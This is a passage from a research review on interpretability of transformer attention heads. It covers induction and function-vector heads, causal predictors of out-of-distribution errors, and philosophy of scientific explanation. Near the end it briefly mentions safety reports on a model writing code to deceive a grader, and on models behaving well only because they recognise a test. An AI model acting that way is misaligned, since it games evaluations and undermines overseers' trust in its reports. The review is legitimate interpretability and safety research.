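|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
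| Correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did nearly as well as the ordinary model on the standard prompts and better on the stricter ones. Part of the ordinary model's score on the standard prompts evidently came from copying answers in the prompt. Both models began to improve on the stricter prompts at similar points in training, and function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model.

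The token-loss difference, by contrast, rose suddenly in the ordinary model and appeared to worsen over training in the HAPAX model. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden rise, and the two models did not differ significantly. The abrupt improvement that Olsson and colleagues found seems to reflect mainly the ability to copy.

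This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need many induction heads to form suddenly. It may still need some induction heads, because HAPAX weakened them without eliminating them. The main comparison also used only one random seed for each method, and accuracy was low in both models.

### Do stronger induction heads help?

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation the same. At the two smaller sizes, the models trained on this mixture had slightly more induction heads, which appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance was about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had more induction heads and did best on a set of simple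 few-shot tasks, such as choosing or capitalising a word.

Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of that model reduced its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. After training with repeated sequences, the reduction was between 8.7% and 14.5%. Sabry and Belz conclude that extra induction heads can be redundant, so a stronger pattern doesn't mean the model depends on it more.

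The fall of 19.5% may be compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because Sabry and Belz ranked heads by copying behaviour without separating out those that also carry function vectors, and several of their tasks have answers that appear in the prompt. Their models were also fairly small. The results were noisy, since one ablation of random heads improved a small model's score by 17%.

How a model is built can also change the importance of induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two others trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started shallow and grew by duplicating its middle layers during training. The other, a looped model, applied a block of eight layers twice. Removing the top induction heads harmed both few-shot performance and the prediction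 of late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Most strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that already showed this behaviour before duplication. Pure induction heads play a minor role in few-shot learning in the models of Yin and Steinhardt, but this may not be true of other designs.

The looped model also shows that the token-loss difference can be misleading. Its predictions improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model's did, but they started out worse and were still worse at the end of the text.

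### Heads that the classification misses or combines

Choosing heads by a score can leave out some that do the same work. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing five induction heads identified by their behaviour eliminated only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Removing a larger group of heads with closely connected weights eliminated nearly all of it, although the additional heads had almost no effect individually.

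Some few-shot tasks fit neither type. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". The heads that carry the "add one" step work together much as induction heads do, but they pass on an operation instead of a token. None of them were among the function-vector heads.

Heads of the same type can have opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, then asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang selected candidate function-vector heads by how much their output depended on the example labels, and patched each one to find its effect on the answer. Some heads, called "writers", pushed the model towards the correct label, while others, called "cancellers", pushed it away.

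On 500 new prompts per setting, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the correct label's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both together barely changed it, so that test alone would have hidden both effects.

The models were not good at these tasks. In that same combination, accuracy before the ablation was 54.6%, and guessing gives about 50%. The cancellers may therefore matter less in a model that has learned the task well. Their role also depends on the task. One group opposed the correct label in a rule task but supported the correct answer when Wang tested it on antonyms.

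## In language models, do causal features predict behaviour better than correlated ones?

In the bracket and question tasks, attention patterns predicted which rule the models followed, although the models did not clearly need those patterns to follow it. By contrast, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that only features a large language model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. They expect features that merely correlate with right answers on familiar prompts to stop predicting behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

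They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by predicting whether its answer to each prompt was correct. There were five tasks:

- **Names:** two people are at work and one of them gives something away. The model must output the name that occurs only once, as in the task with the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small.
- **Prices:** the model says whether a price lies between two bounds.
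- **Cities:** the model gives the country of a city.
- **Multiple choice:** the model answers questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.
- **Refusal:** after an instruction to avoid the subject of Harry Potter, the model should not reveal which book a passage comes from.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts keep the task the same but change something that should not matter. For example, the researchers replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, or added the option "E. The correct answer is A" to exam questions. Such changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

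### Locating a causal variable by swapping

The search starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a solution. For the names task, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the unrepeated name (first or second) and then outputs the name in that position. The researchers test it by activation patching from one prompt to another. Here is an invented pair:

| Prompt | Names in order | Name that occurs again | Position of the answer | Answer |
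|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Mary, John | John | First | Mary |
| Source | Alice, Bob | Alice | Second | Bob |

If the experimenter copies the right part of the source run into the base run, the position becomes "second" and the model should answer "John", which is wrong for both original prompts. If it answers "Bob", the copied part carried the name itself. If it still answers "Mary", the copied part did not matter.

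The position may be spread over many entries of a vector, so Huang and colleagues used a method that searches for the directions that carry it. If the rows of the matrix Q are these directions (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), the new vector is:

r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The first two terms remove the base vector's content along the chosen directions, and the third replaces it with the source vector's. For example, if each vector has two numbers and only the first encodes the position, a base vector of (3, 1) and a source vector of (−2, 5) give (−2, 1).

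The search adjusts Q over thousands of pairs so that the swap produces the hypothesised answer as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the swap produces that answer. In the names task, the researchers found the position in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name.

### From a variable to a forecast

**Counterfactual simulation** rests on the idea that if the model has computed the position properly, the same internal content should also work in other prompts:

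1. Run the model on the test prompt, record its answer, and save its content along the located directions.
2. Infer the position from the answer. If the model gave the first name, the position is "first".
3. Take k familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and copy the saved content into each run.
4. Count how often the model now gives the name in the inferred position.

score = (number of swaps with the expected answer) / k

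If 9 of 10 swaps give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the original answer is right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model k more times for every test prompt. It checks only whether the internal content and the answer agree, so a model that clearly represents the wrong position would pass. The method therefore works only if the variable is usually unclear when the model makes a mistake.

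**Value probing** is cheaper because it needs no swaps once the variable has been located:

1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, train a linear classifier to read the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the located directions.
2. On the test prompt, take the probability that the classifier gives to the likeliest value.

A probability of 0.98 suggests that the answer is right, while 0.55 suggests that the internal state lies between the two values and that the answer may be wrong. However, a linear classifier can also assign a high probability to a class for a vector unlike any it was trained on.

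Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones, a confidence score and a correctness probe. The confidence score is the average log-probability the model gave the tokens of its answer. The correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers, and it can use any part of the model's internal state.

### Where the causal methods win

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. Its clearest success was on the names task with Chinese names. Llama's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% there, and simulation predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence.

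In the cities task, the researchers could vary how misleading the prompt was. They gave two worked examples with cities from the same country, then asked about a city somewhere else. The confidence scores below come from the best of four versions:

| Country in the examples | Llama's accuracy | Confidence (AUROC) | Simulation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
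| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence was as good as simulation when the examples did little harm (accuracy without them was 90%). As the examples caused more errors, confidence became much less useful, while simulation remained about as useful as before.

The gain was small or absent on MMLU. Confidence did slightly better than simulation on ordinary questions (0.810 against 0.785) and slightly worse on questions with a distracting fifth option (0.770 against 0.810). Huang and colleagues point out that questions on abstract algebra and international law share little except their format. The hypothesis therefore covers how the model picks an option, but not how it works out which one is right.

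### Is it the feature or the method?

The comparison between simulation and confidence changes two things at once, the feature and the way of using it. The correctness probe allows a fairer test, because the same kind of classifier can read a causal variable or something else. These are averages of the published scores over the ten OOD tests:

| What the probe reads | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.78 |
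| The last token of the prompt | 0.71 |
| Background variables, outside the hypothesis | 0.68 |

For comparison, the most basic confidence score averages 0.72. Causal variables beat background variables on seven tests, were about level on two, and did worse on the rephrased names task, scoring 0.665 against 0.749. So causal features help, but less consistently than the eight wins suggest. With Chinese names, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.806 and value probing only 0.611. Simulation's near-perfect score there seems to come mostly from testing what the variable does, and reading the variable can't replace that test.

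A strong causal effect also did not guarantee that a feature predicted well. Swapping some representations in early layers changed Llama's answers almost exactly as expected, yet those representations predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always recognise the city in the prompt but sometimes retrieve the wrong country. Swapping the city's representation would change the answer, but that representation can't predict errors because it is equally intact when the answer is wrong.

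The researchers chose where to read each variable partly by how well it predicted correctness on familiar prompts. This favoured the more predictive causal features, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence that causal features in general predict well.

### Attention patterns as signs of a coding error

The vectors that Huang and colleagues read pass from layer to layer and combine the work of many heads. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to predict correctness from attention patterns alone. They used three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code, and asked them to fill gaps in Java files that were not in the models' training data. Their method has four steps:

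1. Treat each head's attention table over 256 tokens as a greyscale image, and train a vision network to fill in hidden parts of such images. The network's summary of each table is a list of 512 numbers.
2. For each head separately, group similar summaries into clusters.
3. Describe each code completion by the cluster that every head's table falls into. That gives 720 labels in the smallest model and 1,920 in the largest.
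4. Train a classifier built from decision trees to predict from these labels whether the next token is right.

Half of the completions were right, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to just over 70%, depending on the type of code. It was highest for line endings in the largest model. For variable names, true-or-false values and strings, it was only 55% to 60%, about the same as for gaps in random places. The patterns contain some information about errors, but the study didn't compare them with the model's own confidence, so it doesn't show whether they add any information beyond that.

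Next, Katzy and colleagues tested how removing heads affected the model's answers. They ranked the heads by how far each one's label pushed the classifier towards "right" or "wrong", then set the outputs of the heads at either end of the ranking to zero. They tried this on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Removing a small number of heads improved accuracy, whether the heads signalled wrong answers or right ones. If the classifier's signals matched the heads' effects, removing heads that signalled right answers should have reduced accuracy. For line endings, the largest model gained up to 271 right answers out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. For strings, the largest gain was 112, in the smallest model. These gains depend on the even mix of right and wrong completions, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more right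 answers to lose.

Removing many of the heads that signalled right answers, or many that signalled wrong ones, caused a sudden collapse in which every right answer became wrong and no wrong answer became right. For line endings, the smallest model collapsed after losing 400 heads that signalled right answers but only 200 that signalled wrong ones. For strings, the figures were 200 and 100, so removing the heads associated with errors caused the collapse sooner, if anything. Removing random heads, or heads that the classifier hardly used, caused a gradual decline.

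So the classifier found heads that mattered more than most, but the direction of its prediction did not reliably indicate the direction of their effect. Katzy and colleagues guess that several circuits compete to produce the answer, that removing a few heads settles the competition, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit breaks. They say this needs more research. The intervention was also much less specific than the prediction. The classifier used the fact that a head can fall into different clusters on different inputs, whereas zeroing a head removes its whole output, whatever its pattern.

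### Predicting across inputs and across models

Kaufmann and colleagues took the bracket results as a challenge to the idea that only causal intervention can be a basis for explaining behaviour. Huang and colleagues seem to draw the opposite lesson. But the two groups predict different things:

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Katzy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs from case to case | The model | The prompt | The code to complete |
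| What stays the same | The kind of input | The model | The model |
| Where the predictor comes from | Familiar inputs | The prompt in question | The code in question |
| What it predicts | The rule a model follows | Whether one answer is right | Whether one token is right |

Li and colleagues can make their forecast before a model has processed any unfamiliar strings. Huang and colleagues need the unfamiliar prompt, and for simulation they also need the model's answer to it. Their method could therefore flag a doubtful answer, but it could not identify a whole class of problem prompts in advance.

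The difference also explains why both results can be true. Within one model, the weights are fixed and the prompt changes. A feature may correlate with right answers only because familiar prompts resemble each other, and the correlation can disappear on a new kind of prompt. This is less likely to happen with a feature the model uses to compute its answer.

Models in a population have different weights, and training creates the link between a head and a rule. New strings don't change how the models were trained, so a head that is only a by-product of the rule can still be a good sign of it. Changing the training could break the link. Consistent with this, the hierarchical head predicted behaviour less well for combinations of training settings that the predictor had not been fitted on.

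The same quantity can even point in opposite directions in the two cases. In this invented example, three models each process two strings:

| Model | Attention to violations on the two strings | Chance of a right answer | Average attention | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

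Models that attend more to violations are right more often, but each model is less likely to be right on the strings where it attends more to them. High attention to violations is therefore a reason to choose one model over another, but also a reason to doubt a model's answer on a particular string.

Newer work makes predictions from whole circuits, which avoids relying on any one head's attention. *Inside-Out* derives two measures from the causal connections inside vision Transformers. One helps choose a model for new, unlabelled data, and the other monitors a deployed model's performance as the data change. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports three case studies in which the stability of a model's circuits predicted aspects of how it generalizes.

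### A failure predicted from an account of attention

A score such as the AUROC summarises many forecasts. Researchers can also test an account of how heads work by deriving one specific and unlikely prediction from it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, after working out how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text.

The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens rather than characters. It has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. In the main example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is about 50, and the next word is "aluminum". The word does not fit, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

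According to Gurnee and colleagues, some heads count characters from the previous line break. Others, called boundary heads, compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Each line break token encodes the width of the line it ended. A boundary head's queries and keys match best when the current count is slightly below that width, so the head attends to the earlier line break as the count nears it. One such head would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

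The researchers supported this account with interventions. They replaced the part of the internal state that represents the character count with its average for another count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing that part made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the marker "@@" instead. This makes sense in a diff, where the count may need to start after the marker, but it suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose would make the heads count from the wrong place. The researchers put the marker into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to both the marker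 and the line break, and inserting the marker disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

As a control, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these also looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more. The marker also caused the model to make errors when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

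It would be hard to guess from the model's ordinary output that these two characters would interfere with line breaks. The prediction came from knowing where the heads attend and how the model uses the result, which is much more than knowing that a pattern correlates with a behaviour. However, the test doesn't rule out the possibility that code-like characters make the whole text look less like wrapped prose, and so make a line break less likely for reasons unrelated to counting. Blocking the heads' attention to "@@" while leaving it in the text would help separate the two explanations.

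### Simplified accounts that fail on new inputs

An explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can still be wrong about new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying the model to match the explanation. If an explanation is right that only certain features of the queries and keys matter, a model that keeps only those features should behave like the original.

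Researchers trained two-layer Transformers to predict closing brackets in strings of 20 bracket types nested up to ten levels deep. The models' second layer attends mainly to the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers simplified this layer by keeping only the directions along which queries and keys vary most, by replacing each query and key with the centre of a cluster of similar ones, or by giving all the attention to the token with the highest score.

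With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified model's main features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, were too coarse for the new arrangements. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

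Giving all the attention to one token led to the opposite error. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but on strings with deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, which got only about 75% right. On some of those strings, the original attended most to the correct bracket but also gave too much weight to others. Reading a head by its largest weight, as Clark and colleagues did with BERT, would miss such errors.

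Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so testing on unfamiliar inputs does not always reveal a bad simplification.

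These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who also located their variables on familiar prompts. Huang and colleagues searched for directions by their effect on the answer, whereas Friedman and colleagues kept the directions with the most variation, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the answer. Huang and colleagues also had an easier task, since predicting whether an answer is right doesn't require reproducing it.

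### Reading activations without a known mechanism

In most real cases, nobody has a tested hypothesis about the steps behind a model's answer. General-purpose tools for reading activations might help in such cases, but they did not help AI agents predict the effects of prompt edits in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues mentioned earlier. CHIVE, the system behind these tests, finds most of its examples in responses to real users' prompts.

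In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but the one called "max" did not set the maximum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

The test turns such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. An AI agent reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some agents could also use one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about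 Gemma:

| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools clearly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, and the other scores barely changed. Allowing more tool uses or trying other instructions made no difference.

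The agents did take the tools' output into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they mentioned a causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but they added almost nothing to what the agent could already tell from the conversation.

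In one failure, a correlated reading misled the agent. Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that the model had produced a well-known name without copying it. The agent lowered its estimate that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

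The test is harder than Huang and colleagues' test. The agents had to predict the response to an edited prompt from activations on the original one, without a hypothesis about the steps involved. They also could not change any activations, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. Counterfactual simulation, the most successful method in the earlier study, depends on such changes. The null result therefore applies only to reading activations and does not show how much interventions would have helped.

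The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and an agent had to discover it. In those tests, the quirk often showed up in the activations as a topic that was not in the prompt. But the causes that CHIVE finds are parts of the prompt, so the tools mostly show the agent what it can already read.

Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post by the CHIVE team, notes that these reports often cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to deceive a grader, and that the tools may work better there. The team still recommends treating causal claims based on the tools' output as no more than suggestive. One author adds in a comment that the tools are most useful where editing the prompt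 is impractical. For example, a realistic test of whether a model would do serious harm is very hard to build, so the tools could help determine whether a model refrained only because it recognised the test.

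## Does a successful prediction show that we understand how the model works?

Gurnee and colleagues worked out what a model's counting heads do and used this to predict, correctly, that inserting "@@" would disrupt its line breaks. Li and colleagues correctly predicted which rule bracket models would follow without knowing whether the models used their hierarchical heads to follow it. Whether a successful prediction amounts to understanding depends on what an explanation has to contain, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s.

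### Explanation as prediction after the event

When a mercury thermometer goes into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) explain in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that the glass heats and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass.

In their view, an explanation like this is an argument. Its premises describe particular conditions, such as the hot water, and general laws, such as how glass and mercury expand. Its conclusion describes the event. They set four requirements:

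1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could in principle test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

Anyone who knew the premises in advance could have used the same argument to predict the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the event has happened. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. If it is correct, a successful prediction from true laws also explains the event.

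Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, reviews the counterexamples that critics raised. A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon:

s = h / tan θ

If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = s · tan θ. Both deductions meet all four requirements, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Similarly, a law linking falling barometer readings to storms would let us deduce a storm without explaining it. Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but couldn't explain them.

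Salmon divides the symmetry thesis into two claims. The first, that every explanation could have served as a prediction, holds for explanations that deduce an event from laws, because it means little more than that the conclusion follows from the premises. The second, that every prediction could serve as an explanation, fails because the four requirements allow deductions from an effect to its cause, as with the shadow, and from one effect of a common cause to another, as with the barometer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* points out that Hempel's account deals only with logical form and leaves out any physical connection between an event and the facts that supposedly explain it. Hempel later treated the second claim as an open question.

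When the laws are statistical, we may be able to explain an event that we couldn't have predicted. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so the untreated infection explains a case of paresis. But only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

Forecasts from attention heads are statistical too, and Hempel recognised another difficulty with statistical explanations. Most streptococcus infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so the treatment seems to explain a patient's quick recovery. If we then learn that the strain was resistant to penicillin, the recovery becomes unlikely, although the original premises are still true. In the bracket task, about 46% of the deeper models without a hierarchical head follow NESTED, so if we knew only that such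 a model lacked the head, we would lean slightly against NESTED. Learning that it has two layers and the strongest weight decay would reverse the forecast, because every model with those settings learned NESTED. Hempel therefore required that if we know a case belongs to a narrower class with a different probability, a statistical explanation must use that class.

### What an explanation needs besides a correct prediction

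The obvious diagnosis is that a flagpole causes its shadow, not the other way around. Salmon at first tried to capture this with probabilities alone, by requiring an explanation to cite the factors that change the probability of the event. This rules out one type of bad explanation. For example, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because they don't change his chances.

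A hierarchical head would pass Salmon's test, however, since models with one are more likely to follow NESTED even when depth and weight decay are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that probabilities of this kind don't determine the causes. The statistical relations among A, B and C can be the same whether A causes B and B causes C, or B causes both A and C. Salmon later abandoned the attempt to define explanation by such probabilities.

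#### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward bases explanation on interventions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he requires a causal explanation to show how an outcome E would have differed if the conditions C had been different. The explanation gives a relationship E = f(C) and the actual value of C, from which we must be able to derive both the actual value of E and the values E would take under interventions on C. An intervention is a change to C that affects E only through C, if it affects E at all.

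This restores the direction of explanation that the flagpole example lacked. Replacing the 10-metre pole with a 12-metre one lengthens the shadow from 17.3 to 20.8 metres, but lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground leaves the pole 10 metres tall. The pills also fail as an explanation, because the man would not have become pregnant without them.

By this standard, the attention pattern in the question task does not yet explain anything, since the models' answers barely changed when Li and colleagues flattened it. But under Woodward's definition, C causes E if at least one possible intervention on C would change E, and two kinds of ablation don't cover every possible intervention. An ablation may also not count as an intervention in his sense, because it can push later layers into abnormal states and so affect the answer by another route.

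Li and colleagues defend correlational research by pointing to a similar problem in genetics. Editing a single gene with CRISPR can activate p53, which suppresses tumours. Researchers can then unintentionally select cells with a defective p53 response, which distorts cancer studies. Meanwhile, purely correlational studies have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers. Li and colleagues ask why mechanisms should be easier to isolate in a neural network. The comparison is a good reason to distrust careless interventions, but it doesn't make a correlation any more explanatory.

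#### The mechanists' requirement

Other philosophers think that knowing how an outcome responds to changes is still not enough to explain it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, as on a slide rule, give the same answers as a person doing multiplication but don't explain how most people multiply. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model of the brain explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between the model's elements and those of the mechanism behind the phenomenon.

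Craver's main example is the set of equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations let researchers derive many electrical properties of neurons in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Their model gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but it did not describe what made them do so.

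If researchers explain a bracket model's answers by saying that it detects violations, their explanation is correct only if some part of the network detects violations and later parts use the result. Predicting the answers correctly doesn't establish either condition.

Not everyone accepts the requirement. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that work in computational neuroscience creates difficulties for it. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical explanation of neural behaviour that she thinks doesn't fit the mechanists' framework. Both draw on the idea that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. For example, magnets and liquids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and physicists explain this by showing that most of their physical differences don't matter. An explanation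 of why many differently wired networks all learn NESTED might also have to ignore the wiring, but it would still have to show why the wiring doesn't matter, which a correlation between heads and rules does not show.

### Why a false model can predict better

The statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the best model for prediction may differ from the best model for explanation, even when both use the same data. The reason is that the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

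expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is variation that no model can predict. Bias comes from describing the relationship wrongly. Variance comes from estimating the model from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different estimates. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to keep the total error small and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

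Suppose an outcome depends on a strong cause and a weak one, and the weak cause adds 1 to the outcome. A model that includes both causes has no bias, but with little data its estimate of the weak cause's effect might have a standard error of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error. A model that leaves out the weak cause has a bias of 1, which adds only 1² = 1. The incomplete model predicts better until there is enough data to bring the standard error below 1.

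In the random-split test of the bracket models, Li and colleagues fitted each predictor on 150 models. With so few cases, a crude summary could easily predict better than a correct description of the mechanism. The best predictor in that test used a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay, which don't describe how a trained network computes anything. A higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that a predictor better explains how the models work.

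Neural networks can also predict a system well without capturing what drives it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on networks trained on planetary orbits. These networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing them revealed no Newtonian mechanics. In networks trained on data from single cells, attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate which. In a separate study, such networks did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when someone disturbs the cell. Woodward would use this kind of question to test an explanation.

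### The case for prediction

Li and colleagues start from a standard most scientists would accept, that someone who understands a system should be able to predict how it behaves under new conditions. Much research on the insides of models instead tests how they respond to artificial changes inside the network, such as flattening attention heads. Users don't make such changes, but they do give models unfamiliar inputs, so an explanation that holds up under every ablation but fails on new inputs would be of little use to them.

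Someone choosing a model to deploy can use a forecast without knowing why it works. Suppose a developer must choose among two- and three-layer bracket models and needs one that rejects most badly nested strings. By the counts reconstructed earlier, a model picked at random would fail this requirement about 29% of the time, and a model with a hierarchical head only about 4% of the time. The developer would make the same choice whether ablating the head raised or lowered the model's accuracy.

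Li and colleagues compare such forecasts to the tolerances that engineers specify for an instrument so that users know where it may fail. They suggest that internal structures associated with particular languages and tasks might show whether a model can handle a given task in a given language. A developer with examples of the new inputs could test the model on them, so forecasts are most valuable when nobody has such examples or they are expensive to collect.

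#### Instrumentalism

This position is based on instrumentalism. Realists hold that the things a successful theory describes, such as quarks or gravity, exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we observe, whether or not its theories describe what lies behind the observations. Li and colleagues call their objective instrumentalist. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network, and consider it enough that they can infer the structure from the traces it leaves.

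This position is only partly instrumentalist. If an algorithm leaves traces in the attention patterns, it is something real in the network that helps produce them. Li and colleagues seem to treat the attention head as only a tool for prediction, but the algorithm behind it as real. These views are consistent, just as a sailor can doubt that a barometer's needle affects the weather without doubting that air pressure exists.

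Li and colleagues also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests a way to make this position precise. Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more efficiently than by listing every item. Beliefs and desires can be real in this sense if we can predict what people do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, even if nobody finds a separate object in the brain for each belief.

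The bracket models' answers to the 1,000 OOD strings illustrate this. Listing a model's answers takes 1,000 bits, one for each "true" or "false". If the model labels 90% of the strings false, describing its answers as "false, with these exceptions" takes about 470 bits with an efficient code. If it labels 55% false, the same kind of description still takes about 993 bits. But for the 18 models that go by the first bracket, the rule "false if the first bracket is a closing one" replaces nearly the whole list. By Dennett's standard, this rule is a real pattern in those models, although nobody has isolated the circuit behind it.

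#### Marr's three levels

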